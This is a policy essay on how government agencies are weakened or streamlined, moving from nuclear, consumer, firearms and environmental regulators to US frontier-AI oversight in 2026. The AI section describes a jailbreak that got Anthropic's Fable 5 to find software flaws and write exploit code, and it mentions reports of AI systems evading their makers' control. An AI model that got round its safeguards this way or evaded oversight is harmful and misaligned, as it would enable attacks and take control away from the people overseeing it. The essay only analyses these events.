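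By September 2026 the rewrite covered 47 regulations and 71 guidance documents, according to a letter to the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, on the website of the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026). Sonal Patel (2026), in *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, described a 553-page proposal. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance noted in its *NIA Statement on Eight Nuclear Regulatory Commission Proposed Rules* that the agency had almost finished proposing its new rules. An agency without experienced engineers and lawyers could hardly have drafted so much so quickly, so the expertise that the NRC had built up to restrain the industry also helped a president loosen the rules.

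Some of the changes save time without obviously weakening safety. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026) reports that in October the NRC decided to start hearings while its staff are still reviewing an application. Most cases should now take about a year. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026) describes another October rule, which lets companies use data from reactors that the Energy or Defense departments have tested. The companies must still identify any differences that could affect safety.

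Other changes are riskier. The expert committee that questioned the Detroit reactor in 1956 will concentrate on safety-significant issues, such as "truly novel or noteworthy" technologies, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). The committee's chairman supports this, and experts' time is limited. But the Three Mile Island accident began with a minor fault in a conventional reactor, so a familiar design can still contain a serious danger. The committee survives partly because Congress wrote it into law in 1957, and Trump could only order the NRC to shrink it to the legal minimum.

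In July the NRC also proposed fixed thresholds to replace its requirement that plants keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable", even when doses are already below the legal limit. The requirement assumes that any dose does some harm. Scientists have long disagreed about the effects of very low doses, so a competent agency might well reconsider it. But Trump's order declared that assumption flawed before telling the NRC to review it, which makes it harder for outsiders to tell whether the evidence or the president changed the agency's position.

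Nieh told an energy conference in June that "independence does not mean isolation" and that rising demand for power required faster decisions (Acharya, 2026, *‘Independence does not mean isolation’*). The September letter supported efficient regulation but questioned whether the NRC had studied the combined effect of so many changes. Later that month *Nuclear Power*, a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, recommended that the NRC better assess its staffing needs, since it expects many more applications. The new rules are too recent to have a safety record. The NRC may be making equally good decisions in less time, or it may be approving designs with questions still open, as the AEC did in 1956.

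### Deciding well and delaying

People on both sides often confuse two kinds of government capacity found in the history of nuclear regulation. One is the ability to find out which reactors are dangerous and to stop or fix them. The NRC's office for studying operating data added to this ability. The other is the ability to delay projects, whether good or bad. New York used it by refusing to plan an evacuation, which required no knowledge of reactors.

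Suppose companies want to release ten AI models and one of them is dangerous. A testing centre with an 80% chance of identifying it in a month can clear the other nine and will probably stop the dangerous one. A procedure that holds all ten for a year without testing them only postpones the harm. Delay does more good if somebody uses the year to make the dangerous model safe, or if most of the models are dangerous. The AEC's record of using such time for safety is discouraging, because it had years to study emergency cooling and spent much of the money on a new kind of reactor.

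AI safety advocates have asked for both the capacity to delay AI and the capacity to decide well about it. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful AI systems. The institute wanted developers and independent experts to write safety rules during the pause, and it also wanted capable new regulators. It later signed the September 2026 letter to the Senate, which called for binding standards and independent audits. The April request for NIST funding was only for the capacity to decide well, and so are most of Winter and Bullock's proposals. Advocates of a treaty to limit frontier AI mainly want delay, and some would want it even if the testers were excellent.

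An advocate who wants good decisions should welcome a faster process if its tests are as good, and should worry more about the NRC's narrower expert reviews than about its shorter hearings. An advocate who thinks nobody can yet build frontier AI safely, by contrast, has reason to value slow hearings and lawsuits, because they can work under a hostile administration and did work against the AEC while it was promoting nuclear power. But an administration can rewrite the rules they depend on, as the NRC did for Seabrook and again in 2026.

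Companies can use delay as well. The AEC's hearings on emergency cooling lasted a year and a half and delayed the final safety rule. An AI company with good lawyers could use similar hearings to hold up a safety standard while it kept releasing models.

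## Starving an agency: how it is done and what it leaves behind

Lawyers could slow the Atomic Energy Commission because Congress had required hearings and let courts review the commission's decisions. The political scientist Terry Moe argued that the groups fighting over an agency often want such provisions. He claimed in *The Politics of Bureaucratic Structure* (1989) that "American public bureaucracy is not designed to be effective", according to the summary in Wikisum's *Moe*. Opponents who cannot stop Congress from creating an agency can still demand concessions in its design. They ask for procedures that let them take part in, appeal and delay decisions. They also want politicians to control appointments, and officials to justify each decision with formal studies.

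The agency's supporters also make it harder for the agency to act quickly or change course, because they expect to lose power one day and want to protect it from the next government. They write detailed statutes, limit the number of political appointees, hire professionals who will resist interference, and send disputes to court. Moe thought supporters would never choose these measures on technical grounds alone. Similarly, governments in Cukierman and colleagues' model leave a poor tax system behind because they fear their successors.

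Moe also thought that choices made at an agency's creation usually matter more, and last longer, than later changes. If he was right, a group that wants a federal AI regulator should worry more about the procedures in the bill that creates it than about its first budget.

### A safety commission that issued three standards

One of Moe's examples is the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), which Congress set up in the early 1970s to protect people from dangerous household goods. He described its structure as "a means of political attack and defense". *Back-Door Rulemaking* (Scanlon and Rogowsky, 1984), which Scanlon co-wrote while he was a member of the commission, reports that the CPSC's first chairman had forecast 20 compulsory safety standards a year. The commission planned 100 between 1977 and 1982 but had issued three by 1978.

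The original law set unrealistically short deadlines and made the commission rely on outside groups that offered to draft its standards. Congress relaxed both requirements in 1978, but in 1981 it required the commission to give an extra round of notice, analyse costs and benefits at the start and end of each rulemaking, and defer to an industry's voluntary standard if that was likely to reduce the danger enough. Over the next three years the commission began one substantive rule, which it dropped in favour of a voluntary standard.

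The commission turned instead to recalls, which it could demand for any "defect", a word the law did not define. Companies settled more than 98% of the staff's preliminary allegations before the commission issued a formal complaint, partly because toy makers feared headlines about killing children. Scanlon and Rogowsky objected that such a settlement could set a standard for a whole industry without public comment or proper review by the commissioners. Congress had made rules so hard to write that it pushed the commission towards a method that gave its officials more discretion. The same could happen with AI if Congress made safety rules hard to issue but left officials free to threaten companies one at a time.

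The commission's design did not keep it independent either. The law provides for five commissioners with seven-year terms, but by August 2025 only two remained. On the day one of them left, they voted to give nearly all of the commission's powers to the chairman, who stayed on alone, according to Arnold & Porter's *CPSC* (2025). RideApart's *Consumer Product Safety Commission Battle Comes to a Head* reported that Trump had nominated two more Republicans by June 2026 and that 30 consumer groups wrote a joint letter of protest in July.

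### Weakening an agency without changing the law

*Starving* an agency means deliberately weakening it through its budget, staff, data or leadership while leaving its legal duties in place. *Structural Deregulation* (Freeman and Jacobs, 2021) uses its title phrase for presidents doing this, and contrasts it with ordinary deregulation, in which an agency repeals a rule. Officials repealing a rule must usually publish their reasons and defend them in court, and the next administration can reverse the decision by the same process. A president who leaves posts empty doesn't have to publish reasons or defend them in court. The Administrative Procedure Act, the main law on how agencies make rules, exempts matters of management and personnel, and courts generally do not apply it to the president.

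The most obvious way to starve an agency is to cut its budget. Richard Nixon also refused to spend money that Congress had appropriated. Other presidents have left agencies without permanent leaders, loaded them with busywork, damaged their reputations or ignored their experts. Relocating an agency can remove staff without dismissing anyone. In 2019 the Agriculture Department moved most of two research agencies from Washington to Kansas City, and most of the employees told to move declined.

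A hostile leader can combine several of these methods. In 2017 Trump put Mick Mulvaney in charge of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, an agency Mulvaney had once sponsored a bill to abolish. *Administrative Sabotage*, a law review article, reports that Mulvaney declined to request money for the bureau's operations. Congress had let the bureau draw its money from the Federal Reserve so that hostile legislators could not cut it off, but this protection depended on the director asking for the money.

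Freeman and Jacobs found little in existing law to stop any of this and concluded that only Congress could. They also noted that a president of any party could use the same methods. That president's successor then has to spend time rebuilding the agency instead of governing.

### The firearms bureau and its missing register

The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) traces guns that police recover from crimes. Since 1968, federal law has required gun dealers to hold a licence and record buyers' names. But a 1986 law forbids federal law enforcement to use "any system of registration" for guns, owners or sales, as NCJA's *To Perform Routine Gun Traces, ATF Now Needs Two Weeks* explains. Gun-rights groups defend this ban because they fear the government would use a list of owners to confiscate their guns. In *ATF Proposal Would Make Older Crime Guns Untraceable*, Parsons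 (2026) counts four provisions of federal law that prevent such a register.

ATF staff therefore have to follow each gun from sale to sale. They give the serial number to the manufacturer or importer, follow the gun through the wholesaler to the dealer, and find the first retail buyer in the dealer's paperwork. If the dealer has gone out of business, they search the records that closed dealers must send to the bureau. In 2022, NBC News' *'It's just insanity'* reported that boxes of paper filled nearly every corridor of the tracing centre and that 40 shipping containers stood outside, each holding up to 2,000 boxes.

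Scanning the paper records has not solved the problem. An ATF official told Scripps News, in *ATF handcuffed by archaic records system*, that the bureau scanned records as pictures of pages into a "completely non searchable" system. But Parsons, writing in September 2026, says staff can search closed dealers' records by serial number, though not by name.

In 2015 an average trace took four to seven business days, according to The Trace (2016), a news site that covers guns. By 2022 a routine trace took 12 to 14 days. Without the ban, the centre could use a searchable database, which would give the answer at once and probably make its 350 employees unnecessary.

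The service is still useful. ATF handled nearly 655,000 trace requests in the 2025 fiscal year, about 75% more than in 2015, according to its *Fact Sheet*. An ATF leaflet defending the centre's work (ATF, 2026) reports that roughly three-quarters of requests produce a lead and that staff can complete urgent traces within hours. After a gunman killed seven people at a parade in Highland Park, Illinois, in 2022, ATF traced the gun he left behind to its buyer, whom nobody had suspected, and police arrested him within hours.

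The ban has held partly because GAO auditors checked whether ATF was complying. Between 2000 and 2016, ATF combined the electronic records of closed dealers on a single server. The auditors found that the law did not allow this, and ATF deleted all 252 million records.

Forty years after Congress passed the ban, gun-rights groups are still winning concessions. In May 2026, ATF's *Firearm Records Retention Periods* (2026) proposed that the bureau destroy most records from dealers that have closed after 20 or 30 years, and let dealers still in business discard their own. One aim was to calm fears of a register. *Comment on Proposed Rule on “Firearm Records Retention Periods”* (2026), by the gun-control group Everytown, cites ATF's estimate that a 20-year limit would have made 49,920 successful traces fail in the 2024 fiscal year, and adds that no later government could recreate the records.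 According to *GOA Argues ATF's Record Rules Barely a Good Start* (2026), from the gun-rights site Bearing Arms, Gun Owners of America wants more of the records destroyed and argues that keeping them so long amounts to a register. Knighton's *House Oversight Hearing on ATF Record Retention Unveils Stunning Facts* (2026), on the same site, covers a House committee hearing on the records held in November.

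ATF has also had less money and unsympathetic leaders. Congress cut its 2024 budget by nearly $50 million, according to the Center for American Progress. In 2024 the bureau revoked 195 dealers' licences. The Smoking Gun's *ATF Investigations Plummet Amid Immigration Crackdown* reports that a former official told CNN the bureau revoked none in the first quarter of 2025.

Whether the ban on a gun register counts as sabotage depends on which danger one has in mind. Police looking for a murderer have reason to object to the slower traces it causes. Other people fear government lists, and the census office's release of names in 1943 shows that this fear has some basis. They can accept slower traces in exchange for a safeguard that has outlasted the terms of seven presidents, including some who wanted stricter gun laws.

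### Congress closes its technology office

The congressional Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) advised lawmakers on scientific and technical questions for more than 20 years. *Congress's Science Agency Prepares to Close Its Doors* (Leary, 1995) reported wide praise for its impartiality. OTA cost $22 million a year, less than 1% of the $2.4 billion that Congress spent on the legislative branch, according to AIP's *Pessimistic Outlook for Office of Technology Assessment* (1995). But a new Republican majority wanted to reduce government spending, and Senate leaders were looking for $200 million in savings from the legislative budget. Congress stopped funding OTA, which closed in September 1995, although the law that set it up remained in force.

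Some members of Congress expected two larger congressional bodies, the Congressional Research Service and GAO, to take over OTA's work. GAO did not begin technology assessments until seven years after OTA closed, according to the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Congress Needs the Office of Technology Assessment*. The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* reports that GAO completed 16 between 2002 and 2019, whereas OTA had produced hundreds in its lifetime. GAO created a dedicated unit in 2019, and two years later the unit had more than 100 expert staff. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Returning Science and Technology Assessment to Congress* said the unit had made good progress but was being held back by GAO's cautious culture.

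Supporters have repeatedly tried to revive OTA. Rush Holt, a Democratic congressman, asked for $20 million a year in 2001 and $30 million in 2004, according to AIP. The Federation of American Scientists' *A New Push for the Office of Technology Assessment* (2010) reported that he asked for only $2.5 million in 2010 to restart the office, with the budget growing to about $35 million later. Dozens of organisations supported him, but his attempts failed.

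Another attempt to revive OTA failed in 2019, largely because of a review that Congress had commissioned. The reviewers preferred to strengthen GAO and the Congressional Research Service, according to Physics Today's *The dream of a more science-savvy Congress refuses to die*. At a hearing that December, members broadly agreed that Congress needed better technical advice, but only a few wanted the old office back, according to an article on Rep. Casten's website (2019). GAO's partial replacement for OTA had made the office harder to revive, because Congress could meet the demand for advice by expanding the services it already had.

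OTA's closure also shows that keeping an agency closed can take little effort. Its supporters needed a majority in Congress to restore the funding, so no powerful industry had to campaign against it year after year. Members risked little by refusing to restore the money, because better advice benefits the public slightly and in ways that few voters notice.

### The Environmental Protection Agency under Anne Gorsuch

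The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) recovered much faster. In 1981 Ronald Reagan chose Anne Gorsuch, a Colorado lawyer and former state legislator who distrusted the agency, to run it. Estimates of the cuts to the agency differ, partly because they use different starting years and measures. The Daily Climate's *Profiles in Scourges* puts them at 22% of the budget and nearly 20% of the staff. The Rockefeller Institute's *Rebuilding Federal Environmental Protections* finds a 27% fall in the operating budget between 1980 and 1983. A research group's report, reposted by Desdemona Despair, gives 21% of the budget and 26% of the staff.

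In a debate at the time, printed in Resources' *The EPA Today and Yesterday*, one speaker complained that Reagan's latest EPA budget request was a third lower than Jimmy Carter's last one. Another replied that departing presidents inflate their final requests, knowing that Congress will ignore them. That was a fair objection to the comparison, but it didn't answer the complaint about research, for which Reagan had requested almost 50% less than the agency spent in 1981.

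Enforcement cases fell sharply under Gorsuch, according to Marketplace (2017). Congress investigated how she was running Superfund, a programme for cleaning up toxic waste, and in December 1982 the House voted to hold her in contempt for withholding documents. The dispute led her to resign the following March. According to Bunk's *How Reagan’s EPA Chief Paved the Way for Trump’s Assault*, staff celebrated with eight cases of champagne when the agency's top lawyer also left a few weeks later. Reagan replaced Gorsuch with William Ruckelshaus, the agency's first administrator, who had a good reputation there. The report on Desdemona Despair describes the Gorsuch years as the greatest exception to a long period of growth under presidents of both parties.

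The EPA had advantages that OTA lacked. Its legal duties were specific, and voters who lived near a toxic dump could see when it neglected those duties. Gorsuch also cut the agency quickly and publicly, which gave Congress and the press someone to blame. A slower decline may attract less attention. The EPA's budget fell 23% between 2010 and 2013 without any comparable scandal, though it fell from an unusually high level and under a president who supported the agency's work.

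The agency's recovery did not protect it from later proposals for cuts. In March 2017 the White House reportedly drafted a plan to cut its staff by 20% and its budget by 25%, according to The New Republic, almost the same cuts Gorsuch had made.

### How fast expertise leaves and how slowly it returns

Since 2025, staff losses have been much more widespread across the federal government. GAO's *Federal Agency Workforce Changes* (2026) found that nearly 378,000 people left 22 large agencies in 2025, while only about 127,000 joined. The workforce at those agencies shrank by more than 11% between December 2024 and January 2026. By then the government had fewer employees than at any time in at least 15 years, according to the Partnership for Public Service's *The Federal Workforce One Year into the Trump Administration*.

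Scientific agencies had some of the larger losses. APS News' *Science Policy News from AIP* (2026) reports that the number of federal employees in the physical sciences fell 12% between 2024 and 2025, after falling 8% over the previous 26 years. The National Science Foundation lost more than 30% of its staff, and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, which forecasts the weather, lost about 20%.

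The president's 2026 budget proposed a net cut of roughly 6% in the federal workforce, but the administration had cut it by nearly 10% by November 2025, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Administration’s Radical Personnel Cuts Bypassed Congress and Lacked Transparency*. Congress had funded the posts and left the agencies' duties unchanged. The administration says that 92% of those who left did so voluntarily, but critics quoted in FEDmanager's *OPM Reports 317,000 Fed Departures in 2025, DoD Largest Drop in Number* call the departures a "forced exodus" because officials had pressed people to go. The agencies lost these workers' expertise whether or not the workers chose to leave.

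Headcounts don't measure the experience an agency loses when people leave. At the Office of Personnel Management, the government's personnel agency, GAO found that 57% of those who left between December 2024 and March 2026 had at least 11 years' service. The office also lost 41% of its employees under 30, according to MeriTalk, so it has fewer people to train as replacements.

Suppose an agency with 100 staff loses 30 in a year. If it then hires 12 people a year while six leave for ordinary reasons, it needs five years to return to its old size. By then, its new employees will have at most five years' experience there. Replacing someone who had 20 years' experience would take another 15 years, unless the agency persuaded a former employee to return.

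Max Stier, who heads the Partnership for Public Service, expects the repair to take "decades". His organisation exists to support the civil service, and the recovery has hardly begun, so nobody can test his estimate yet. Older cases suggest that recovery times vary widely. Fred Iklé restored the arms control agency within a few years of Nixon's cuts, and the EPA resumed growing after Gorsuch left. Both agencies had kept their legal structure and most of their staff. OTA lost all its staff, and GAO took 24 years to create a dedicated unit for the same kind of work.

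AI expertise may be somewhat easier to replace because it goes out of date quickly. A government that hired good engineers from AI companies in 2029 would have little need for what its former testers knew about the models of 2025. Secure laboratories, procedures for handling companies' secrets and the companies' trust would take longer to replace. CAISI could lose these as well as its testers.

Staff losses can also frustrate the president who causes them. Bednar (2025) argues that as presidents tighten their control over an agency, it may struggle to hire experienced experts, which makes it worse at carrying out their policies. The Defense Department had the largest fall in staff numbers, which might give some comfort to an advocate who fears the present administration. But a department that cannot recruit AI engineers can buy AI from a company, so these losses probably weaken the government's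 ability to check AI more than its ability to use it.

### When starving works

Starving the firearms bureau and OTA worked for decades, but the EPA's opponents soon lost ground. Three conditions help explain the difference.

| | Opponents needed only inaction | Steady political backing | Nobody else could do the work | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATF and a gun register | Yes | Yes, for 40 years | Yes | No register, and slow traces |
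| OTA | Yes | Enough to refuse funding each time | No, GAO took over part of it | Closed since 1995 |
| EPA, 1981–83 | Mostly | No | Partly, since states also regulate pollution | Gorsuch resigned and growth resumed |

Political backing seems to matter most. The gun-control group Everytown claims nearly 11 million supporters, yet the ban on a gun register has survived because repeal would need a majority in both houses of Congress and the ban's defenders watch for any attempt. Opponents of an office gain little by closing it if another office does the same work. The replacement for the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) was slow and limited enough that OTA's opponents still got most of what they wanted.

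Starving an agency can also be self-perpetuating. An understaffed agency performs badly, and its poor record then becomes an argument against giving it more money or new duties.

AI companies that oppose regulation often meet the first condition, because if the government cannot test a model, the companies can release it anyway. Advocates who fear loss of control or misuse by terrorists do not meet it, because they need someone to find the dangerous model and stop its release. When such a group refuses to support CAISSI's budget, it copies the gun lobby's method without having the gun lobby's advantage. The companies benefit from the weaker centre immediately, while the group must hope that a better government rebuilds it in time.

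Advocates who fear domination by the government sometimes need it only to refrain from acting. For example, they may want to prevent officials from using AI to combine tax, immigration and medical records into one file on each citizen. The ban on ATF keeping a gun register is an encouraging precedent, because it covers a specific kind of record and auditors can check whether ATF has kept one. But ATF is the only body in the country that traces crime guns, whereas an agency barred from building a surveillance system can hire a company to run one. A ban on AI surveillance would therefore have to cover what the government buys as well as what it builds.

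A large government project to build AI could be starved in similar ways. Congress could refuse to fund its computing centre, and a president who opposed the project could use the methods that Freeman and Jacobs describe to empty the offices working on it. But the staff would probably move to AI companies, and a later president could hire them back or pay for their work under contract.

Even a well-drafted ban needs defenders for as long as the danger lasts. Suppose each two-year Congress has an independent 10% chance of repealing it. The ban then has a 59% chance of lasting ten years and a 12% chance of lasting 40. If its defenders reduce the risk to 2% per Congress, those chances rise to 90% and 67%. Advocates who expect the most dangerous decisions about AI within a decade therefore need less endurance than the gun lobby has shown, but they have much less time to organise.

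## Forceful action with little expertise: the United States and frontier AI in 2026

A government can act forcefully on AI even when its testing centre is weak. In 2026 the US federal AI testing centre had an annual budget of about $10 million and lost two directors. That year the administration also blacklisted a leading AI company, forced its two newest models off the market and controlled who could first use a rival's. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* (2026) describes these as interventions in individual companies, without clear rules, by an administration that had made opposition to AI regulation central to its agenda.

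### The Department of War and Anthropic

The dispute over Anthropic's contract limits on surveillance and autonomous killing began in February. The Department of War (also called the Defense Department) designated the company a supply chain risk, which banned its products across the federal government, according to ClearanceJobs (2026). OpenAI signed a contract for classified work a day after the government punished Anthropic for trying to negotiate (Center for American Progress, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, 2026). In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the law professor Rozenshtein (2026) called the designation "legally dubious". Anthropic and the government were still in court in August.

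Krell, a critic whom ClearanceJobs quoted, said that the NSA, which is part of the Department of War, had exempted itself from the ban so that it could keep using Anthropic's Mythos. It had found no other model as good at discovering software flaws. The NSA's expertise protected its own access but did not change the department's policy towards Anthropic.

### Executive Order 14409

The order grew out of the White House's reaction to Mythos, which Anthropic announced in April. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, suggested vetting new models before release "just like an FDA drug". In May Trump withdrew a draft order hours before he was due to sign it, over concerns that it would slow American companies competing with China. The version he signed on 2 June cut the review period from 90 days to 30 and added a clause ruling out compulsory licensing.

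The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out a voluntary process:

1. Several agencies develop a classified test of how well AI models can hack.
2. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
3. The developer gives the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners".
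4. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

The test covers hacking but not pathogens or loss of control. The Commerce Department, which houses the testing centre, has only a consulting role. The order also creates no enforceable rights, so a developer could not sue under it to challenge an unfair designation.

The order assigned new work without providing new money. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found it unclear what resources agencies would have to test frontier models. The order also told the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse to coordinate finding and fixing software flaws, but the Treasury had not specifically requested money for one in 2027. Three days after signing the order, Trump directed national security agencies in a memorandum to work with companies to make the most advanced models "broadly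 available" to their staff.

Some people who want stricter oversight still welcomed the order. Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) argues that the order would create the hardest part of a compulsory system, a reliable way to measure when a model has become dangerous. Testers can check whether a model has exploited a software flaw, but experts disagree about how to measure its help with a biological weapon. The article's main objection is that developers can refuse to take part. If this view is right, a later Congress could make the review compulsory using a test that already exists.

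The value of that test depends on whether anyone outside the NSA can correct it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. It proposes adding outside assessors from federally funded research centres that take no money from the developers, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. These centres could catch technical errors. But the Defense Department would choose them and already has contracts with them, so they would offer less protection to a company the department was fighting in court.

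### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only selected organisations could use it, for defensive work. Researchers at Amazon then found a *jailbreak*, a way round Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon's chief executive raised the matter with the Treasury Secretary, according to The Next Web (2026).

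David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. On 12 June the company received the Commerce Department's order to cut off access for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. It had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. The Associated Press called the order the government's most significant step so far to restrict access to advanced AI (*Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline*, ABC News, 2026).

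Rozenshtein explains that the government probably used export control law, under which the Commerce Department can send a company a letter that immediately requires it to get a licence, without first inviting public comment. The department had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but no administration had used export controls to restrict access to an AI model. The law did not clearly cover people who use a model over the internet, because the model never leaves the company's servers. In January the House had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access.

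The order affected Americans only because Anthropic could not separate them from its other users. If AI companies start checking nationality, a similar order would have less effect on Americans. But the companies would then hold records of which users were foreign, and immigration officials might want those records.

The government gave more than one reason for acting. Sacks said that a trusted partner had shown how the jailbreak could make a "cyber weapon" work, and that export controls were a reluctant last resort. Amazon was a major investor in Anthropic and supplied it with computing power, so it had little obvious reason to invent a problem. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that another official told Axios the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems. This reason would have applied even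 if the jailbreak was minor.

Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* defends cutting off access to a model before examining the technical evidence, as the cautious course when foreigners might gain dangerous hacking abilities. This is reasonable when the possible harm is severe and the danger is specific to that model. If other public models can do the same thing, cutting off one of them prevents very little.

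Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that the order gave no details of the security concern and that the government had provided only verbal evidence. The company had seen the jailbreak used to find a few minor flaws that were already known, and said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a process set out in law and "grounded in technical facts". Days earlier, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for the government to have this power and to use it after a third-party assessment.

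*Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) later reported that all eight other models Anthropic tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic stood to benefit from this result, but it named the models, so testers who had the Amazon report could repeat the comparison.

On 26 June the government let a group of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocked harmless programming requests more often. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, help develop standards and report malicious activity, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable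 5, clearing the model’s return*.

Anthropic also promised the government expanded early access to its models, staff to work alongside official testers, and computing power for the testers' research. The government gained some testing capacity from the dispute, but that capacity depended on one company's cooperation. Bove (2026) called the settlement a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

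### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 on 26 June but, at the government's request, released it to only about 20 partners. The Next Web reported that no US company had previously launched a frontier model under a government-managed access list. OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, called the change "bad news". The company said it did not want this kind of process to become the "long-term default", according to the analysis firm Stratfor. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

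The government did this without an export control order and more than a month before the executive order's framework was due. Saif Khan, a technology adviser under Biden, said, according to PYMNTS, that officials had done "no preparatory work" and hired none of the experts they needed. He called the resulting system "almost vibes-based". Khan is a critic from the previous administration, but the government had published no criteria it could have cited to rebut him.

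The administration finished the framework in early August. The White House did not plan to publish it, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), and a source said the framework relied on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces". According to its text, nothing in the framework restricts open models after their release. CBS News (2026) reported that it was still unpublished on 10 September.

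Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asks whether the framework stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Britain's AI Security Institute helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch. If the framework prevents such work, American developers will lose a skilled tester that is independent of the White House.

In September the administration turned back towards self-regulation. After reports of AI systems evading their makers' control, Trump asked companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact. In October he named four officials to lead a new Super Intelligence Force, which has no authority from Congress (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reported that Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, might let the industry set up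 its own body for safety and security standards. Such changes make American policy hard for foreign governments to rely on. In July, Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) had already called the administration's approach volatile and warned that it was undermining global work on AI safety.

### A testing centre without a permanent director

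The government hired a director for its testing centre in April and dismissed him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months. Since then the head of NIST, the centre's parent agency, has also served as the centre's acting director, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). In August members of Congress began asking why the centre had stopped publishing reports on the safety of particular AI systems. By then OpenAI, whose models the centre evaluates, had asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

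CAISSI's staff were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry, while others think that closer contact with the president could bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money. Both could happen. Under Nixon, the head of the arms control agency had a legal right to advise the president, but it gave him little protection. CAISSI's officials have even less, because an informal arrangement may leave no record of who told them to change a finding.

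CAISI, as the centre was then called, did take part in the dispute over Fable 5. Anthropic said that the centre's researchers had tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". But this was the company's summary of an assessment of its own product. If CAISI had published the tests, outsiders could have seen whether its researchers had reservations and when they reached their conclusion.

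### Would more expertise have prevented the June order?

The events of 2026 support two opposing lessons for safety advocates. The first is that keeping CAISI weak did not restrain the government. The Commerce Department could send Anthropic its order without help from AI testers, and because no tests were published, the public could not judge whether the order was justified. A stronger CAISI might have persuaded officials to choose a milder remedy.

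On 26 June, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed a procedure for handling reported jailbreaks (CNAS 2026). CAISI and the NSA would receive each report, reproduce the jailbreak, test it on other companies' models and assess its severity. They would also share the results across the government and decide what to make public. If Anthropic's comparison was right, this procedure would have found the same abilities in older models, and officials would have had to explain why they were restricting only Anthropic.

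Anthropic said it had made a version of this comparison by the evening of the order, so the work may not have needed many people or much time. The company had also tested Fable 5's safeguards with the US government before launch. So some of the necessary expertise already existed, but no rule required the Commerce Department to consult it. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) adds that the administration almost certainly acted before the NSA had finished the tests that were supposed to identify dangerous models.

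This weakens the case that capacity alone would prevent crude orders. In the earlier break-even example, an agency that prevented all the harm from forceful action without expertise cut the required chance of good use from 75% to 37.5%. An agency that prevented only 30% of that harm would cut it to about 64%. Better testing still helps, but much less when officials can ignore the results.

The opposing lesson is that advocates should favor giving officials less power, because officials will use any added power as they used export controls in June. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the controls on Anthropic as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel the company, and the government reportedly did not plan similar controls on comparable models. Adam Thierer, a fellow at a libertarian think tank, said in R Street Institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That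 lasted 2 weeks* (2026) that "taking down Anthropic" had apparently become the administration's first priority.

The government delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 even though Altman had endorsed the executive order, which is evidence against revenge as a full explanation for its treatment of Anthropic. Officials did treat OpenAI more gently, making a request before launch rather than issuing an order after it. But OpenAI had shown them its plans in advance and agreed to their request, while Anthropic, by Sacks's account, had refused to withdraw Fable 5. The difference in treatment could reflect either hostility to Anthropic or the companies' different responses.

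Even if hostility was the motive, refusing to fund CAISI would not have prevented the order, because the Commerce Department used authority it already had. The order is a stronger reason to limit that authority, and to be careful about expanding it, than to oppose hiring testers.

A well-funded centre under White House control could still help officials make an abuse look justified. If they had published a selective CAISI report alongside the June order, they might have convinced more people that the order was justified. Advocates who support a larger budget for the centre therefore have reason to ask at the same time for protection against political editing of its findings.

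### Licensing without a licensing law

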